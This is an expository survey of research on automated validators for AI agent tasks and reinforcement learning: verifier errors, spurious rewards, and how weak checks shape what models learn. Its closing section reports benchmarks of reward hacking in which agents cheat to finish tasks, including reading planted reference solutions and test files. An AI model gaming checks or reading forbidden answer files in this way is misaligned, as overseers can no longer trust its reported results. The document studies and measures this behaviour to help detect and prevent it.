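Checker code written by a language model usually gives the same verdict each time, but it may test the wrong thing. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a language model turned existing computer tasks into sequences of executable steps and wrote a check for each result. Of the 135 accepted final verifiers, 76 referred only to values computed during the run. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the task pipeline more fully.

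Suppose a clerk asks an agent to add up the bus depot's March invoices and email the total. The agent selects the invoices, adds them up and sends the email. A generated check might look like the first line here:

```
generated:  emailed_total == sum(invoices selected in this run)
repaired:   emailed_total == sum(invoices selected in the reference run)
```

If the agent selects April's invoices by mistake, the emailed total still equals their sum, so the generated check passes. The check would catch an error in the addition or a typing mistake in the email, but not the wrong month.

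The second line shows Hu and colleagues' repair. They run the task's reference steps once, record every intermediate value, and put those values into the check. Only the final output still comes from the run under test. If March's invoices add up to 18,400 euros, an email with April's total now fails.

In the pipeline's mutation test, Hu and colleagues kept a task only if the repaired checks, or a comparison of its final outputs and stored data with the reference run, caught at least half of its planted errors. Of 417 candidate tasks, 327 qualified. Without the repair and the comparison, only 3 would have qualified, and in the median task the original checks caught none of the errors. They removed the repair and the comparison together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

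Even with both in place, 5,929 of 17,857 planted errors (33%) went undetected, though some were probably harmless. Half of a task's planted errors could go undetected if the task barely met the threshold.

The repaired check also depends on the reference run being correct, and that run follows steps that a language model wrote. Hu and colleagues compared the reference values with the original benchmark's grading rubric. For 53 of the 135 tasks, specific values such as amounts or dates matched. The other 82 had no such values and qualified because their wording overlapped with the rubric. If the model had misread "March" as "April" when writing the steps, the repaired check would reject every correct email.

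### Expected outputs from existing software

A program that already does the task can supply the expected outputs instead. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* uses this approach to make 3,000 tasks from existing scientific and technical software, without a language model generating any of them. The agent sees examples of a program's inputs and outputs and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The harness then runs both programs on hidden inputs and compares their outputs.

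In one task, the example input produces a gear with six teeth and the hidden input should produce one with eighteen. A program that always draws six teeth produces a valid 3D file, so a format-only check would accept it. Of 2,781 runnable programs by Qwen3.8-Max, 1,591 failed this way, giving the same output for different hidden inputs.

The stress test of this verifier covered 100 tasks that had not been used to tune the altered outputs. The 9 errors in 1,200 cases were unevenly distributed.

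| Kind of output | Invalid outputs accepted | Valid outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 2 of 752 | 0 of 376 |
| 3D geometry | 1 of 48 | 6 of 24 |
| All | 3 of 800 | 6 of 400 |

The overall rate of false rejections is 1.5%, but the rate for geometry is 25%. A developer who builds only 3D tasks should therefore expect a rate much higher than 1.5%.

In a further review, people judged 200 of the cases without seeing the verifier's verdict. By their final judgements, the verifier accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. The intended labels were wrong in 4 of the 200 cases (2%), so the 0.4% rate of false passes in the larger test is too precise to take literally.

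These error rates are low partly because this task is easier to check than the invoice task. "Correct" means behaving like the existing program, so the harness can compute the right output for any input. No such program exists for a new task such as the report on electric buses.

### How well models write validators

In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues measured how well models write validators without a reference solution. The model receives the same instructions and environment as an agent solving the task. The researchers run its validator on hidden test cases, which include correct solutions written in different ways, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to get around the check. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 test cases.

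The table shows six of the 19 models. The score is the first column plus the second, minus 100.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
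| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted an average of 79% of valid solutions on tasks that check tool calls, 40% on changes to software, and 28% on tasks that check an agent's interactions or the data it leaves behind.

Many of the validators rejected every test case. In the detailed records, which cover nine models, these validators caused 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. They also inflate the second column of the table, because a validator that rejects everything rejects all invalid solutions.

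In a separate set of 222 validators from GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 rejected every solution in each of four test conditions. The reported averages imply that the others accepted more than 90% of valid solutions and rejected about 90% of invalid ones. A developer could therefore find most of the problems by running each validator on one solution known to be correct.

The score in the table, divided by 100, is roughly *J*, the difference in pass rates that determines whether training favours good outputs. It is positive for every model, but a validator that rejects everything has a *J* of zero and gives every attempt at its task the same reward. Also, the test cases were written for the benchmark, so a model in training might make a different mix of mistakes.

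### Why the validators reject correct work

Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 validators that had rejected valid solutions and found requirements that the tasks didn't contain. In one shopping task, the validator had to identify three office items. Its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a banking task, the validator's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup, so it rejected any solution that used the lookup.

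The models had tested their validators before submitting them. For eight of the 16, the tests used only solutions that the unnecessary requirement allowed. For example, one validator for a software fix accepted an edit to one file, but the model never tested it with an equally valid edit to another. The models submitted the other eight even though none had ever accepted a correct solution.

More reasoning did not solve this. GPT-6 Astra's overall score changed by about one point between low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, it often used up its limit of 20 program runs before it finished testing. On tool-call tasks in one harness, its validators accepted 63 more valid test cases but also 128 more invalid ones.

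Running the task did help in one case that Yin and colleagues examined, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a validator for a product exchange. In the Claude Code harness, the model carried out the exchange to see what the database should contain, and its validator accepted all nine valid solutions. In another harness, the model relied on an exchange it had never run successfully, and its validator accepted none of them. Carrying out the exchange first resembles the reference run in *CUA-Recovery*.

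### Faults in the surrounding code

Many established benchmarks also have faulty validators. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of defects in the original benchmarks. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which they dropped mostly because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Language models can also help find such faults. In the Veritas audit, one model reads a validator's source code and looks for a wrong output that the validator would accept or a correct one it would reject. A second model tries to refute the finding. The audit counts a defect only if running the validator confirms it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed defects in 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. One of its validators, for a gene analysis, did not penalize the agent for listing extra, incorrect genes. In DeepSWE,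 a coding benchmark, the hand-written checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution even when one piece was missing.

The harness that runs the checks can cause more errors than the model that wrote them. In the web-service experiment by Sion and April, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifying model's tests wrongly required something, usually behaviour the specification had left open. Their own harness caused more errors, because it reported a failure for every test designed to run with several inputs when it had been unable to run those tests. They discovered this only when the model that had built the service rejected the supposed failures.

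## What models learn when a check passes wrong answers

Training on a weak check taught one model to translate every mathematics problem as `False` and another to answer in single words. But a reward that does not depend on content can also raise a model's scores. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues improved some models' mathematics results by rewarding only answer format, and even by rewarding answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of validator errors, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

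### Better scores from a coin toss

A coin toss passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, so *J*, the difference between their pass rates, is zero. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, training should therefore favour neither. Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out an ability the model already had, through a side effect of GRPO called *clipping*.

Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, pushes up stop counting once the probability has risen by 20%, and pushes down stop counting once it has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so for that token the limit only cancels pushes down. The random pushes then no longer balance, and the model's most likely choices become even more likely. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason in a style like computer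 code.

Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse. Even the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the model had seen the older test. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

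*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorization as the explanation, and identifies network layers that it says cause a switch from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so the tests that rely on those questions assume part of what they need to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account. It reports that the clipping effect is too small to provide a signal, and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

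A format-only reward may also do better than a coin toss if correct answers have the right format more often than incorrect ones, because *J* is then above zero and the reward favours correct answers without checking them. In either case, a rise in test scores after training is weak evidence that the validator was any good. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also report results for random and format-only rewards.

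### Random and repeatable errors

Suppose a model answers the question "How many seats do 17 buses with 24 seats each have?" four times, with 408, 398, 41 and 380. Only 408 is right. For 41, the model added the numbers when it should have multiplied them. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its *advantage*, which compares its reward *rᵢ* with the group's:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

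In this example, two faulty validators each pass 408 and one of the three wrong answers. The first passes a random wrong answer each time. The second always passes 41, which someone put in the answer key by mistake. The table compares their effects with that of a correct validator. The random column averages three rounds in which the model gives the same four answers and each wrong answer passes once.

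| Answer | Correct validator | Random error | Repeatable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 398 | −0.58 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| 41 | −0.58 | −0.33 | +1.00 |
| 380 | −0.58 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

Both faulty validators have the same error rate. The random one weakens the preference for the correct answer, 408, but every wrong answer still becomes less likely on average. The other rewards the wrong answer 41 exactly as much as 408 in every round. As 41 and 408 become more common, more groups contain only those two answers. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so they give the model no signal to prefer 408.

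There is good evidence that training tolerates random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. At 50%, where *J* is zero, the model didn't learn. But the tolerance varies. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

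The evidence that training amplifies repeatable errors is just as good. Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, trained models on arithmetic with validators that wrongly passed answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct validator. When it was the opening word "Certainly", the share ended at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the model already produced it. Training with a judge model that tended to pass typical openings of a reasoned answer had the same effect, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

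The two positions therefore mostly concern different errors. Neither covers the errors of ordinary test suites, which are repeatable but not deliberately easy to trigger.

### A test suite with natural gaps

Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extension that adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks, one rewarded using the original tests and the other using only the added tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with the same random seeds and computing power. Zhang registered the main analysis before the data existed, specifying that a difference of up to 1.5 percentage points would count as negligible.

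On tasks outside the training set, the models trained on the added tests did 0.20 points better than those trained on only the original tests. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left the models hardly any worse.

The upper limit stayed inside the margin under all six statistical methods that Zhang tried, and in two other model families. The result is more sensitive to the definition of a correct program. Zhang scored every model on the added tests alone, while the official MBPP+ score requires a program to pass both sets. The two sets have no test in common for 313 of 378 tasks. Zhang also audited the 2,821 rewarded programs that the added tests rejected and could confirm only about 48% as wrong (interval 36% to 61%), so the stronger suite evidently rejects some acceptable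 programs too. Scoring on the added tests probably favors the models that trained on them, which makes the small gap more convincing.

With the original tests as the reward, the Qwen model improved less on held-out tasks whose tests were especially weak, but this secondary result is much less robust. One of the other two model families showed signs of the opposite pattern, and there was too little data on the second to tell.

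The wrong programs did not become more common during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps. The untrained models had already written the same ones, so 16 sample solutions per task were enough to predict before training which tasks would reward wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80). In the largest category, all 55 distinct wrong programs looked like honest attempts.

Zhang concludes that training selected for mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The experiment covers only small models and short training runs, so it can't rule out that larger models would learn to do so.

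### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for training to do real harm. They assume a fixed validator that never rejects a correct answer. Let *p* be the share of answers that pass and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then *p*(1 − *q*). At some point in training the reward will rise while correctness falls if, and only if, there is a moment when

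*p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt*

Training improves correctness only if the gain from more answers passing is larger than the loss from more of the passing answers being wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers pass and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. Training then raises the pass rate to 60%. If the share of passing answers that are wrong rises to 30%, correctness improves to 42%. If that share rises to 40%, correctness falls to 36%, even though the reward increases by the same amount in both cases.

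Whether *q* grows depends on how the different kinds of answer are related inside the model. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the directions in which a change to the model's parameters most increases the (log) probability of correct answers, of wrong answers that pass, and of rejected answers. Then *q* grows when

*(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0*

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour wrong passing answers even more. In the bus example, learning to write the four required headings would make both real and filler reports more common, and it might increase filler reports more. The second term is never negative, and it increases with *q* if the directions stay the same, so wrong passing answers can become self-reinforcing once there are enough of them.

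Moya and colleagues also proved that even a complete training record of prompts, answers, verdicts and parameters can't show whether any passing answers were wrong. The record would look the same either way, because training uses only the verdicts. A person who reads the answers can tell that "config" doesn't explain a Python function, but she is using knowledge that isn't built into the validator.

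The proposed remedy is to audit a sample of the passing answers, label each as correct or wrong, and use the labels to correct each training update. The correction makes wrong passing answers less likely and correct ones more likely, provided it outweighs the validator's reinforcement of the errors. In an experiment with a language model, the validator's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend. The theory leaves out false rejections and treats training as a smooth process without sampling noise, so its conditions are more useful for explaining what happens than for predicting a real training run.

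### Wrong answers that pass everywhere

A wrong program in Zhang's experiment passed the tests of one task, whereas the Lean statement `False` compiles for every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Wrong the Same Way*. Their tiny model multiplies two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and chooses each answer from the 100 two-digit strings. Their validator accepted the correct product and one wrong string for each prompt. They kept the error rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string.

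| Stage | Wrong share of passing answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, with a different wrong string for each prompt | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, with one wrong string for all prompts | 16.0% | 84.0% |

This happens because all the prompts share the same parameters. If the validator accepts "97" for one prompt and rejects it for the other 63, training on those 63 lowers its probability on every prompt, including the one where it earns a reward. If the validator accepts "97" for every prompt, none of them lowers its probability. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own parameters, the number of prompts that shared the wrong string made almost no difference.

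The 16.0% is an average of ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, five below the starting level and five above it. With a larger learning rate, the shared wrong string became the dominant answer in most cases, and at the largest rates even the unshared strings became more common. The effect of sharing was more consistent. At every learning rate where training converged, wrong answers ended up more common when more prompts shared them.

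The error rate also poorly predicted how a repair would affect accuracy. Accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between repairs that removed the same number of errors, depending on whether they removed the mistakes that the model repeated across prompts.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagreed about the harm from false passes. If the result holds for large models, it is a problem for format-only checks, which will often accept the same empty output for every prompt, so no prompt makes the model less likely to produce it.

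### Degrading an exact validator

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several kinds of validator error on one task. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an agent's action by citing which of ten features, such as the agent's role or the tool it wants to use, mattered to the decision. Only 124,416 situations are possible, so a validator program can compute exactly which features those are. The researchers damaged this validator in seven ways and trained the model with each version for 150 steps.

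The model's true score before training was 0.731. The table gives the results for the exact validator and three damaged ones.

| What the validator rewards | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| The right features and no others | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
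| Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The validators in the second and third rows don't penalise padding, and the model learned to cite more features. In one late example it cited eight when three were enough.

The validator in the last row ignores the explanation. The model nearly always stated the right decision already, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps had no signal. Random noise slowed learning. Other faults, such as failing to distinguish similar features, did little harm because the validator still usually ranked a better explanation above a worse one.

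Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes by testing the validators on prepared explanations before training. They measured how often each validator ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. The validator that rewarded citing enough features ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, compared with 50%, no better than chance, for the one that checked only the decision. The decision-only validator still did less damage in training, because padding did not raise the model's reward. So they also needed a short trial run to measure how often all the answers would get the same reward.

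In ten further runs with other models and settings, training on the padding-prone validator always ended with a lower true score than training on the exact one. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. The size of the difference varied too much to predict, and five explanations the researchers had registered in advance didn't account for it.

### How often current models cheat

Developers also want to know how often a finished model will exploit a weak check. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, its home page listed rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's news report on the launch, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж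 конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench and put a folder with the reference solution and the tests among the agent's files. Software recorded whether the agent opened either, so no judge was needed. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files. The models are a little older than the newest ones on Gray Swan's tracker.

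| Model | No warning | General warning against hacks | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but doesn't know every loophole. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The figures miss any cheating that doesn't involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues call them a lower bound.

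How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on two other reward hacking benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one, where passing the tests means contradicting the specification, and on at most 2% in the other. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on the contradictory tests. A rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee a similar rate in another harness.

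Even a cheating rate of zero would not make a weak check safe, because these benchmarks don't count honest mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, cheats on 8 and makes an honest mistake on 150. If the validator passes all the cheats and 60% of the mistakes, 98 wrong results pass, including 90 honest mistakes. Those 90 would still pass if the agent never cheated, and a developer who trained on the verdicts would reward the model for each one.
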